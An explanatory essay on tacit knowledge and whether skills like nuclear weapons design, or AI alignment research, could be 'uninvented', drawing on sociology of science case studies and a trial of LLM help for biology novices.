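# Tacit knowledge and the uninvention of technologies, from nuclear weapons to AI alignment research

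## Tacit knowledge, explicit knowledge and what uninvention means

In debates about nuclear disarmament, people often say that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented, because even if governments dismantled every warhead, the world would still know how to build more. In 1983 the Harvard Nuclear Study Group, made up of American defence and international relations scholars, compared the discovery of nuclear weapons to the discovery of fire and concluded that "the atomic fire cannot be extinguished".

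The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi disputed this in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They argued that making nuclear weapons takes personal skill that documents do not contain, and that this skill could disappear if design stopped and nobody trained successors. By "uninvention" they mean losing so much of that skill that making the technology again would be more like inventing it than copying it.

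The common claim assumes that scientific knowledge is impersonal, public and cumulative. MacKenzie (1996) describes this traditional view in *Knowing Machines*, a book of essays that reprints the article. In this view, once someone publishes a finding, anyone with a good library can use it, and the stock of knowledge only grows. MacKenzie and Spinardi contrast this with a newer view, which had emerged over the previous three decades, that much of what scientists know is local, belongs to particular people and need not accumulate.

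MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that if the traditional picture were true of the bomb, there would be little reason to doubt the common claim. The disagreement is also narrower than it looks. The Harvard group itself expected that a disarmed world would have to "reinvent" its weapons, but it assumed that the knowledge needed to do so would survive intact. MacKenzie and Spinardi question that assumption.

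### Two kinds of knowledge

Explicit knowledge is information or instructions that people can put into words or symbols, such as a textbook, a circuit diagram or a computer file, and can therefore store, copy and pass on without meeting. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has put fully into words, and perhaps nobody could, so people cannot pass it on through documents alone. These definitions are MacKenzie and Spinardi's, and others writing about the spread of nuclear weapons have adopted them. For example, *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, quotes them in discussing where would-be nuclear states find their workforce.

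The hedges in the second definition matter. Some knowledge is tacit only because nobody has written it down, and it could easily be recorded. Other knowledge may be impossible to capture in writing, however detailed. Calling a craft tacit doesn't specify which kind of knowledge it involves (most crafts probably involve both), and the chance of preserving it on paper depends on the kind. The definition also allows that documents may help a great deal without being sufficient.

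The standard example of tacit knowledge is riding a bicycle. Most people who can ride could not say how they do it. MacKenzie and Spinardi knew of no textbook on the subject. Adults who teach a child to ride show the child roughly what to do, rather than giving a long list of instructions, and then accept that the child will learn slowly and make many mistakes.

Much laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper version of their argument, MacKenzie and Spinardi ask the reader to imagine giving written instructions for a delicate experiment to somebody off the street, even somebody well read in science. That person will fail at first and learn slowly, if at all. Experienced scientists sometimes do little better with an unfamiliar procedure, as the sociologist Harry Collins found when he studied laboratories trying to build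 a new laser.

The idea of tacit knowledge goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) wrote, "There are things that we know but cannot tell." He also used the example of cycling, which he could do even if he had no idea, or the wrong idea, how he kept his balance. His explanation was that a skilled performer attends to the whole performance and relies on its parts without attending to them. A batter who looks at the bat instead of the ball, for instance, spoils the stroke.

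Polanyi argued that people can teach a skill without being able to put all of it into words. Teaching works, he said, only as far as the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry out the instructions, and through that effort discovers something the teacher could not say. He allowed that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, and that this may help in training. A learner who has mastered these acts separately still has to find the knack of combining them.

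Polanyi found tacit knowledge in intellectual skills as well as bodily ones. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but that knowledge is useless until they learn to apply it at the bedside, and becoming an expert in classifying insects may take many years of practice. This kind of tacit knowledge is the most relevant to science, where the skill often lies in recognising what one is looking at. Polanyi also held that all knowledge rests on tacit knowing, since somebody has to understand even the plainest written statement. The argument about weapons relies only on the weaker premise that some of the knowledge needed to build a bomb is tacit, and enough of it to matter.

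The philosopher Gilbert Ryle had earlier drawn a related distinction between knowing that something is the case and knowing how to do something, in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, his presidential address to the Aristotelian Society (Ryle, 1945). Kremer explains in *Ryle's "Intellectualist Legend" in Historical Context* that Ryle was arguing against the doctrine that a practical activity counts as intelligent only because the person doing it is also inwardly considering propositions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, recent writers have often misappropriated Ryle, so it is safer to borrow his distinction than the theories others have since built on it. Knowing how is a wider category than tacit knowledge, since a cook who knows how to make a sauce may well be able to write down a recipe that works.

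### Why skill can die while documents survive

Explicit knowledge is very hard to get rid of once many people hold copies. MacKenzie and Spinardi think a society cannot lose it short of a social catastrophe. The history of nuclear secrecy supports their view. In 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, an account of the bomb project, and by 1946 there were reports that a high-school physics teacher had used it to work out the size of an atomic bomb.

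In 1979 the US Department of Energy went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The attempt failed, drew attention to the article and came close to officially confirming some of its guesses. Meanwhile, a student working for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed technical report on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico. Officials had declassified the report by mistake, and the information in it and in the article will not become secret again.

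A skill exists only in the people who can exercise it, and it can be lost in two ways. People get worse when they stop practising, and if they die without having trained anyone, the skill is lost no matter what they wrote down. Apprenticeship guards against the second kind of loss, and the need to pass on tacit knowledge is one reason so many occupations use it.

Such a loss need not be permanent. MacKenzie and Spinardi's example is flint knapping, the craft of striking flakes from a stone to make a tool, which died out long ago in industrial societies. Some modern archaeologists believe they have recovered the skills of the Palaeolithic, or Old Stone Age, knappers. They had to do so without a sufficient set of instructions to copy. Relearning a skill in this way is not guaranteed to be easier than learning it originally was.

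The archaeologists did have some evidence. By fitting the discarded fragments back around a finished implement, a slow technique called *remontage*, they can sometimes rebuild the original stone and infer some, but not all, of how the knapper worked. A modern knapper who makes a convincing hand axe has shown that a method works, but not that anybody in the Stone Age used it. The modern knapper may have recovered the old skill or developed a new one, and there are limits to how well anyone can tell which.

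The difference has no practical importance for somebody who just wants a sharp edge, but it matters much more when people need to know that the new product is the same as the old one and cannot test it.

### The thesis, and what it is not

The argument about nuclear weapons is that if nobody designed or made them for long enough, the tacit knowledge behind them might vanish. People could still make the weapons again, but they would have to redo some of the inventing, because surviving bombs, diagrams and instructions would not be enough to copy from.

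MacKenzie and Spinardi use "long enough" to mean "say, two generations", which is more a figure of speech than a measurement. Their evidence comes from the history of weapons programmes and from interviews with nearly fifty current and former members of weapons laboratories, and they call it suggestive, not conclusive. They make the claim more strongly in the newspaper, where they call the conventional wisdom "largely wrong", than in the journal, where they write of uninvention in an "important (though qualified) sense". The journal version is the one worth testing. In it they take no position on whether a long break in weapons work would be desirable or likely, or whether it would last.

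Abandonment is the most common of several outcomes that can be mistaken for uninvention. Common Dreams' *Not Stuck With Nuclear Weapons*, an opinion piece, recalls Project Orion, a plan for a rocket driven by a series of nuclear explosions, on which the physicist Freeman Dyson and others spent years. The idea is still in the libraries, and nobody had to forget it before dropping it. If nuclear weapons came to seem equally useless, states might drop them too, and it would hardly matter whether designers kept their skills. This is a good reason to doubt that disarmament has to wait for uninvention. But a state that has only abandoned a technology can take it up again as soon as it changes its mind, whereas after uninvention it would first have to relearn how to make it.

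A ban does not immediately remove people's ability to do what it forbids. It becomes uninvention only if people obey it for so long that they lose the skill. Losing documents is closer to the reverse of uninvention, in which the documents survive but nobody can make full use of them. A workforce in good practice could write out much of the lost material again.

Losing factories and suppliers is different from losing skill. The workforce that built the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, peaked at 45,000, and a country without such a plant would face much of that effort however much its engineers knew. In practice, the two losses tend to come together because a plant's staff scatter when it closes, so someone watching a restart go badly may not be able to tell which loss is to blame.

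Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats all this as a single process of "unmaking" a whole weapons complex, including its materials, competencies, institutions and meanings. The erosion of tacit knowledge is one part of that process.

### Deliberate and accidental uninvention

A group of states might attempt deliberate uninvention by letting weapons skills lapse as part of disarmament. MacKenzie and Spinardi doubt that the loss of skill would be enough. Governments would also need to control fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction), and their reasons for wanting the weapons would have to change. The loss of skill would add delay, which MacKenzie and Spinardi compare to friction in a physical system. A country that had to relearn the work, especially one that also had to produce its own fissile material, might take long enough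 for intelligence agencies to notice before it finished. They admit that a world that systematically pursued deliberate uninvention may well seem utopian.

Accidental uninvention can happen even if states keep their arsenals. If they stop designing and testing weapons, the designers eventually retire and much of their knowledge is lost without anyone deciding to give it up. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought this quite plausible, since the declared nuclear powers had just committed to negotiating a test ban and, by their estimate, the United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers left. The outcome would be far from disarmament. Governments would still own the weapons but would rely for advice about them on people who had never seen one tested.

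Deliberate uninvention makes sense only for a technology that somebody wants gone. Accidental uninvention can happen to any skilled work, including work that people badly want to keep, which is why the question applies to artificial intelligence. Alignment research is technical work to make AI systems pursue the goals and respect the limits that their developers intend. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network (a program that learns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote) and how that produces its behaviour. Red-teaming means probing a system for failures before others encounter them.

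All three leave papers, code and data behind, but all three may also depend on judgement that people learn by working beside someone who already has it. If they do, and the work stopped for long enough, people who resumed it could have the complete record and still have to learn much of the craft from scratch.

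## How to tell whether a skill is tacit

Practitioners of almost any skilled trade will say that part of it can't be learned from a book. Sometimes they are right, but sometimes nobody has tried to write the book, and sometimes the practitioners like to think of their work as an art. Anyone who wants to know what a field would lose if all its experts retired has to tell these cases apart.

Sociologists have two methods for telling whether a skill is tacit. One is to watch or interview experts and look for judgements they make reliably but can't turn into rules. The other is to follow a technique as it spreads and see whether anybody reproduces it from documents alone.

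### Watching experts at work

Experts in interviews can often state a rule in outline but not the quantity needed to apply it. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins 2001) records an example. In 1999 a physicist at Glasgow University told Harry Collins that a measurement had probably come out a little low because a thread holding up a crystal had too little grease on it. He could explain that the crystal wobbles with too much grease and the thread sticks and slips with too little, but he could not say how much was right. He judged the amount by eye, comparing the band of grease on the crystal with ones he had seen before.

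MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews with weapons designers about their judgement (discussed in the next section) are evidence of the same sort. *Beyond the Desk* (2026), a more recent example, asked scientists how AI could help with physical work. Many doubted that it could match their tacit skills. One laboratory had considered using AI to place organoids (fragile, lab-grown clumps of tissue) under a microscope but decided that a person would be more efficient and reliable. Another scientist said that AI could draft a protocol for one piece of an experiment but could not plan the whole experiment, because that required knowing how his laboratory was laid out.

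The last example shows a weakness of the method. Somebody could draw a floor plan, so the scientist may well have been describing knowledge that nobody had bothered to record. An interviewer who only hears that a skill is hard to explain can't easily tell this kind of knowledge from tacit knowledge. Experts can also be mistaken about how they do things, like Polanyi's cyclist with the wrong theory of balance.

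People may not remember where they learned something. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) criticised sociologists who mapped scientific communities by counting citations and sending questionnaires, because those methods detect only the influences that scientists can put into words. He wanted a case where he could see whether people had acquired a skill without taking their word for it.

### The TEA laser

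Collins chose the case of the TEA laser, short for "transversely excited atmospheric pressure" laser. A gas laser can give more power at higher pressure, but the electrical discharge that energises the gas then tends to collapse into an arc. Many laboratories were trying to solve this problem in the late 1960s. Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins called "Origin", announced that it had succeeded. It had first run such a laser two years earlier, but the work had been secret.

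The laser was small and fairly cheap, costing between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built one could build the simple version in a few days. Collins could also tell clearly whether an attempt had succeeded, since a laser either works or doesn't.

In the summer of 1971 he located seven British laboratories that had built TEA lasers or were trying to. Two belonged to the government and five to universities. He interviewed their members at length and toured the laboratories, and later did the same at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain.

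He had found the British laboratories by asking each one who else was doing the work. This method would miss a group working alone from published papers, because nobody else would think to name it, and such a group would count against him. So he also sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, checked applications for research grants and searched for papers that cited the original work. These checks turned up no new laboratories, but they were not very sensitive, since they found only three, four and one, respectively, of the seven he already knew about.

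Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Apart from Origin, every laboratory that succeeded had learned from another that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or people moving between them. Collins counted twelve such links, four of which involved somebody going to work or study at the source laboratory. Often people went home after a visit, failed, and then visited again or telephoned.

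Every laboratory that passed on the skill had built a working laser itself. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built one, and both failed.

In an interview with Physics Today, Collins described one detail that went missing. The circuit diagram was accurate, but circuit diagrams don't give the lengths of wires, so a person working from it would naturally put the large, heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead from the capacitor to the top electrode would then be too long, and its inductance (its opposition to changes in current) too high for the laser to work. Somebody who had visited a working laboratory would know to build a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

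Other builders went wrong by being too careful. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried to follow the equations could not overcome the difficulties. Meanwhile, another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that the misunderstanding wasted perhaps six months and £2,000, which a conversation between the British laboratories could have saved.

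Secrecy explains some of this. A scientist at Origin told Collins that a published article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough to let anyone else do it. Some laboratories answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so a visitor who didn't know what to ask learned little. The British universities saw one another as competitors and hardly cooperated.

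But secrecy can't explain all of it, because the people who had built the lasers did not fully understand them. One of them told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how the device worked. Secrecy is also a poor explanation of why the middlemen failed, unless they were withholding information too.

Collins left open whether anyone could ever build the laser from publications. He had deliberately picked a new, experimental field, where tacit knowledge would be unusually easy to see, and he called it untypical of science as a whole. The literature was also improving. One recent article gave scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers, and an American university laboratory had set out to follow it. Its members first telephoned its authors to check the tolerances, then decided to make the electrodes out of a different material.

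He notes in a footnote that a British government laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind Origin in building the more advanced version of the laser. Experienced physicists with plenty of skill in neighbouring work may therefore be able to work out the tacit knowledge for a particular device fairly quickly on their own. This matters for uninvention because a field that had stopped altogether would not have such physicists.

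### The quality factor of sapphire

Collins's later study followed a single skill over a longer period. An object's quality factor, or Q, describes how slowly its vibrations die away, so a bell that rings for a long time has a high Q. Physicists designing gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors made of a high-Q material, which would add less noise to the signal. For about twenty years, Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature. Laboratories in the United States, Australia and Scotland tried to repeat the measurement, but none got above about 50 million until the summer of 1999.

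Some Western scientists wondered whether the Russians had special crystals, or whether their results were right at all. Failed replications prove little in such a dispute, because either the original claim is false or the people repeating the experiment lack the skill. Nobody can settle who performed the experiment properly without first deciding what the right answer is. Collins calls this the "experimenters' regress". It was mostly not a problem for the sapphire measurements, because clumsiness nearly always lowers the reading, so a high value is decent evidence that the experimenter is competent.

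Physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998, and one of the Russians, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then worked in Glasgow for a week. They didn't measure a high Q in either place. Checkhov left a crystal behind, and the Glasgow group tried twenty different ways of suspending it over three weeks but never measured a Q above about 20 million. He had been wrong about how good that crystal was. He came back the next summer with another one, and after another week's work the group measured a Q of over 100 million, the first time anybody in the West had done so.

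The group got a similar result with a crystal grown in America, so the Russian sapphire was probably not the reason for the group's success. A member of the group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

By watching Checkhov, the group had learned a number of things:

- He pumped air out of the chamber for about half as long as they did. The vacuum was worse, but it was good enough for exploratory runs, and he could do more of them.
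- He hung the crystal on a very short thread. A diagram in the Russians' book did show a short thread, but a reader could easily have taken it for a schematic drawing.
- He used fine silk where they had used steel piano wire, and he sometimes greased it by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The book mentioned that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important.
- He went on making tiny adjustments for days before he believed a reading that they would have accepted after a morning.

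The physicists thought the last of these, which they called patience, was the most important. A written instruction to be patient would probably not have had the same effect, because they already thought they were being patient.

Most of this is now in print in Collins's article, so at least some of the knowledge was tacit only for a time. Collins listed reasons knowledge might pass between laboratories only through personal contact. Experts may conceal it, or journals may have no room for it. The expert and the learner may pay attention to different things, so the expert doesn't think to mention a detail and the learner doesn't think to ask about it. Some things need to be pointed at or felt. Experts may do something important without noticing. People can't explain some abilities at all, such as forming acceptable sentences in their native language. He thought none of the knowledge that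 passed from Moscow to Glasgow was of this last sort.

In July 1999, however, an Australian group briefly reported that it had independently repeated the Russian result, using tungsten wire. If that is right, a visit was helpful but not essential. Collins himself said that a scientist can repeat a difficult measurement by reinventing the method. The study also had no comparison group, so nobody can say how long Glasgow would have taken without Checkhov.

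Collins suggested an easy way to help people who can't make a visit. Scientists could report how many months and failed runs an experiment took at first, and how many runs it still takes. Someone who expects to learn to ride a bicycle in a minute will decide after a few falls that it can't be done. Readers who know that an experiment took more than a hundred attempts have a reason to keep going.

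### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins replaced his earlier list with three kinds of tacit knowledge, distinguished by why they stay tacit.

Relational tacit knowledge, such as the length of the capacitor lead, is unwritten because of how people happen to deal with one another. They keep secrets, or they don't realise what the other person needs to be told. People can write down a particular piece of relational knowledge once they notice it is missing, but they can't write all of it down in advance because they can't predict what a future reader won't know.

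Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain, and the usual example is balancing on a bicycle. Engineers can describe the physics of balance and build machines that use it. But people can't calculate fast enough to ride by following the equations, so a written description preserves the knowledge without giving anybody the skill. Still, anyone with a bicycle and a working body can learn by practising, even if the last cyclist died long ago.

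Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society or group, and individuals pick it up by taking part. Collins's example is riding a bicycle in traffic, which requires a sense of what other road users expect and when they will give way. These conventions differ between countries and change over time. In a review of the book, Taber (2013) explains that Collins locates this knowledge in society itself and compares individuals to parasites feeding on it. Collins thought nobody knew how to write it down. If he was right, a long hiatus would damage this kind of tacit knowledge most, because newcomers would have no group of practitioners to join.

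Laboratory craft is hard to classify. According to Taber, the book counts craft knowledge as collective if it spreads only when staff move between laboratories. Yet nearly everything Collins described passing from Moscow to Glasgow looks relational, with some somatic skill mixed in, and he said at the time that none of it resembled people's ability to speak their own language without being able to explain how. The classification matters to anyone hoping to preserve a craft, because they could write down most relational knowledge.

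Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, make the claim about collective knowledge less certain than it was in 2010. Collins used command of a language as one of his main examples of something people acquire only by living among its speakers. LLMs learned to write fluently from text, without being given a list of the rules. So a very large body of writing seems to contain a lot of collective knowledge that its writers never set out to record. It is unclear whether this is also true of laboratory practice, which people write about much less.

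### Is tacit knowledge just knowledge that nobody has paid to write down?

The economists Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray argued in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000) that researchers were using the word "tacit" far too freely. In their view, most of what people call tacit has simply not been written down. Writing knowledge down takes time and money, and people do it when enough others will use the result. If few people need the knowledge, or it changes quickly, it is cheaper for them to talk to each other. Cowan, David and Foray accepted that some knowledge might be impossible to articulate, but thought it had little bearing on the economic questions that interested them.

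They also offered an explanation for why observers overestimate how much knowledge is tacit. A group may have a "codebook" (an agreed set of terms, procedures and standard texts) that its members know so well that they never consult it. A visiting sociologist sees people working without instructions and concludes that none exist.

Collins's studies partly support this. Anyone could have written down the length of a thread or the time needed to pump out a chamber, and the detailed article on the TEA laser shows how much authors can write down when they make the effort. Collins's definition in the sapphire paper, like MacKenzie and Spinardi's, also includes knowledge that is merely unwritten, so he and the economists disagree less about the facts than their language suggests.

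Besides cost, a lack of knowledge can keep people from writing a skill down. Origin's physicists didn't know which features of their laser mattered, so no amount of money would have let them write a complete manual without more research. In 2002 Björn Johnson, Edward Lorenz and Bengt-Åke Lundvall replied to the economists that people can codify practical know-how only in part, and that readers need skills of their own to use what is written. The American laboratory fits that description, because it had an unusually complete article and still telephoned to check the tolerances.

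For uninvention, the economists' argument helps only while there are still experts. Once they are dead, knowledge they could have written down but didn't is as lost as knowledge that nobody could have written down. If Cowan, David and Foray are right, a field can save most of its skill by paying experts to write it down, but it would need to start before the hiatus, when the experts have the least reason to think that anyone will need a manual.

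### Is there anything to pass on?

In *The Social Theory of Practices* (1994), the philosopher Stephen Turner raised a more basic objection. He questioned how a teacher and a pupil could end up with the same hidden thing in their heads, as people who write about tacit knowledge often suggest they do. The pupil can only see what the teacher does and hear what the teacher says, and forms habits from this and a lot of trial and error. Two people's habits may produce similar performances but differ underneath. On this view, it is a mistake to say that anybody transmits a shared tacit object, because there may be no such object.

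The sapphire study includes a small example that might have appealed to Turner. The Glasgow physicists adopted Checkhov's trick of greasing the thread by rubbing it behind the ear. It worked well for some of them, unreliably for others and not at all for those with dry skin. They learned by trial and error whose grease to use and recorded this in the laboratory notebook.

Collins discussed Turner's criticism in *What is Tacit Knowledge?* (2001). The argument about uninvention can hold even if Turner is entirely right, because it requires only that people become competent much faster, or more often, when they work alongside somebody who is already competent. A country would need just as long to rebuild a lost skill whether learners acquire a copy of the teacher's knowledge or build their own. The failed middlemen support this weaker claim, since the learners had a source of information but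 still lacked somebody who had done the work.

Turner's objection is a bigger problem for the idea of collective tacit knowledge, which requires a group to share something beyond the habits of its members. It also makes it less certain whether modern flint knappers have recovered the old skill or developed their own.

### Can a chatbot replace a teacher?

Someone who misunderstands a document gets no correction from it, but they can at least ask a language model questions, and some models answer very well. In early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on written troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to an account published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The account is by someone who helped run the experiment that followed, and who wanted to know whether o3's skill at these questions would help a beginner at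 a laboratory bench.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. One group of 76 could use the internet, including YouTube, but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and worked alone on five tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Their only training was in laboratory safety and, for four hours, in how to use a language model. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

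The main outcome, registered in advance, was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. None of the individual tasks showed a statistically significant difference either, although people with language models did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%).

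So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the language-model group to succeed. They calculated that, at the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They therefore ran an unplanned analysis that pooled the evidence from all the tasks. Its best estimate was that a language model makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be a slight hindrance or a considerable help. People with language models also tended to get further through each task, even when they did not finish.

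The trial was not designed to show whether laboratory skill is tacit. Neither group had a teacher, and without a third group who worked beside an experienced biologist, it is hard to separate tacit knowledge from plain difficulty or a shortage of time. Some of the failures clearly came from errors of explicit knowledge. In the task that involved assembling DNA, the models often gave participants incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

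Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration may convey things like sterile technique or the look of healthy cells better than text does. This fits Collins's idea that some knowledge has to be pointed at, though apparently a stranger on video can do the pointing. Growing cells was also much easier for beginners than the researchers had assumed. People had thought of it as a skill learned from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it without one, so experts' opinions about which of their skills are tacit may not be very reliable.

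The models are also old. Participants began in June 2025 with systems such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and got GPT-5 only for the last two weeks or so. No later randomised trial seems to have tested beginners in the laboratory. The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still cites this trial for laboratory work. It contrasts the result with a 2026 study of biology tasks done entirely on a computer, in which beginners with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

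That contrast suggests that text helps least with hands-on work, though the two studies used different tasks and measures. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running such trials about every six months and warns that nobody yet knows whether they overestimate or underestimate AI's effect outside the experiment.

### A checklist

These questions can be put to any field, including one where all the work happens on a computer.

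- Has anybody succeeded from documents alone? One clear success shows that contact is not essential. Failures count for less, especially if the people who failed were short of equipment, time or general training, or had no good reason to think that success was possible.
- Do people who have worked with practitioners do better than equally able people who have the same documents? Without this comparison, a task that is merely hard will look tacit.
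- Can somebody who knows all the details but has never done the work teach it successfully?
- Does anyone have a reason to hold information back? Competition and secrecy can produce the same failures as tacit knowledge.
- When a newcomer fails, can an expert find out why, and does writing down the reason stop the next newcomer from failing in the same way? If so, the missing knowledge was relational, and the field can preserve it by keeping better records.
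- Would a video or a ready-made tool do instead of a teacher? A black box can remove the need for a skill altogether, as some of the equipment in Iraq's nuclear programme might have done, but only for as long as somebody can supply and repair it.
- Can an outsider tell whether the work has succeeded? Anybody can see whether a laser works. If only experts can recognise a good result, then people trying to revive the field after a hiatus could get it wrong and not find out.

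## The argument that nuclear weapons could be uninvented

MacKenzie and Spinardi do not number the steps of their argument, but it comes down to five premises and a conclusion.

1. Designing and making nuclear weapons takes tacit knowledge as well as explicit knowledge.
2. People acquire this tacit knowledge only by working with somebody who has it or through their own trial and error.
3. It decays when people stop practising, and it dies with them if they have trained nobody.
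4. A hiatus of about two generations would be long enough for it to disappear.
5. The documents, diagrams and weapons that survived would not be enough to copy from.

If all five are true, people who wanted nuclear weapons after the hiatus would have to reinvent them, at least in part.

Someone can accept this and still believe the weapons would come back. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* quotes a paper by Christopher Ford, a specialist in arms control. Ford allows that the writer Jonathan Schell may be right that nobody can erase the knowledge, but he thinks weapons design can be "terribly hard to re-learn after a long absence". That difficulty matters for "virtual deterrence", the idea that disarmed states could still deter one another because each could rebuild its arsenal in a crisis. A state relying on virtual deterrence would need to know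 how long rebuilding would take.

Any skill fades without practice, so the argument depends mostly on how much skill, if any, nuclear weapons require. MacKenzie and Spinardi's earliest evidence on this comes from the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos.

### The plan for Los Alamos

When Los Alamos opened in 1943, physicists already understood the basic idea of an atomic bomb. That April the physicist Robert Serber explained it to the first recruits in five lectures. The physicists still had measurements to make, but they trusted their theory, and it was right about the main point, how powerful the bomb could be. George Kistiakowsky, a Harvard chemist, had argued that an atomic weapon would be only a tenth as effective as a chemical one, but the physicists calculated that it could be at least a thousand times as powerful.

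Some of them concluded that the laboratory would have little to do. MacKenzie and Spinardi recount that Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, advised his friend Edward Teller not to join because he thought that producing the plutonium was the only difficulty and that putting a bomb together afterwards would be easy.

The people planning the laboratory were almost as confident. In May 1942 its future director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, wrote that solving the theoretical problems would require "three experienced men and perhaps an equal number of younger ones". That autumn the physicist John Manley drew up the first plan for the site, with room for 18 scientists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Oppenheimer enlarged the plan only slightly. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

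Manley's plan for 43 people is a fairer comparison for the 3,000 than Oppenheimer's six, since Oppenheimer was counting only theorists. The laboratory still grew to about seventy times the size Manley had planned. Part of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium at Los Alamos instead of beside the reactors that made it. Most of the rest came from practical work that the physicists had expected to be simple.

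### Why the engineering took so much work

Manley later recalled that the scientists had expected to buy one major component from the Army or Navy. Neither made anything suitable, so Los Alamos designed and tested most of the component itself. The work was demanding even with help from the Navy's experts.

The scientists also had to learn to refine and shape metals that hardly anyone had worked with before. Plutonium was so scarce at first that the laboratory hired an entomologist and other biologists, because they were good at handling tiny samples. The explosives had to be made more precisely than any earlier military or civilian use had required, and in eighteen months the experimenters used more than 20,000 explosive castings and rejected many more. They had to invent instruments to record their experiments too, and some of those instruments needed new laboratories.

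Theorists can assume a perfect shape made of a pure material, but the people who make it have to work with material that cracks, traps bubbles or reacts with its container. Each of these problems may need a different trade's skills, and no small group, however clever, could have handled them all. Los Alamos began as something like a large university physics department and became a complex organisation in which most newcomers worked on one narrow task.

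Some of this work took labour rather than skill. For example, the scientists did not entirely trust their new punched-card calculating machines, so a group of women, mostly scientists' wives, spent weeks doing arithmetic on mechanical calculators. The laboratory also had little reason to economise. The plutonium had cost about a billion dollars, so thousands of spare castings were a cheap way to avoid wasting it. The size of the staff therefore reflects how much work people did under wartime pressure, which may be much more than the bomb required.

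The history includes at least one clear case of understanding being passed on in person. When the work moved into the physics of fluids, which the Los Alamos theorists knew less well, their first attempts were too formal and mathematical. They could already handle the equations, but according to the laboratory's own history, they got most of the simple, intuitive ideas they needed to understand the problem from talking to Geoffrey Taylor, a British physicist with immense experience in the field. A good part of what Taylor knew could therefore evidently be put into words when someone asked.

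The laboratory's worst crisis came from a missing fact about plutonium, not from a lack of tacit knowledge. In the spring of 1944 the scientists discovered that plutonium from reactors behaved differently from the small samples they had studied. In July they abandoned one of their planned weapons, and colleagues had to talk Oppenheimer out of resigning. Once the scientists had measured the difference, anyone could read about it in a report.

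A sceptic could extend this to the whole project and argue that the physicists simply lacked explicit knowledge that metallurgists and engineers already had. MacKenzie and Spinardi take this possibility seriously but think the historical record counts against it. They hold that conclusion tentatively because historians did not write the record with this question in mind. They also warn against extrapolating from the 1940s to the present, since machines now do some of the work that once took skill.

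Los Alamos is therefore good evidence that knowing the physics was not enough, but weaker evidence that the missing part was tacit knowledge. The first people to do something have no instructions to follow, so we can't tell from their difficulties whether good instructions would have been enough. The Soviet and British programmes are a better test because they began by trying to copy the American bomb.

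### What designers meant by judgement

Between 1989 and 1991, MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty people, most of whom worked at or had retired from Los Alamos or its sister laboratory in California, Livermore. By then weapons design had become routine, and some people in the laboratories found it dull. Designers had some of the world's fastest computers and simulation programs, which they called "codes", of up to a million lines. If explicit knowledge could ever replace skill in weapons design, it should have done so there.

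The designers denied that it had. The physics behind the codes was mostly well established, but nobody could calculate from basic principles exactly what a particular weapon would do. One designer said that people could not even write down all the relevant equations, let alone solve them. Another said that the codes explained at best 95% of the physical phenomena, and sometimes only half.

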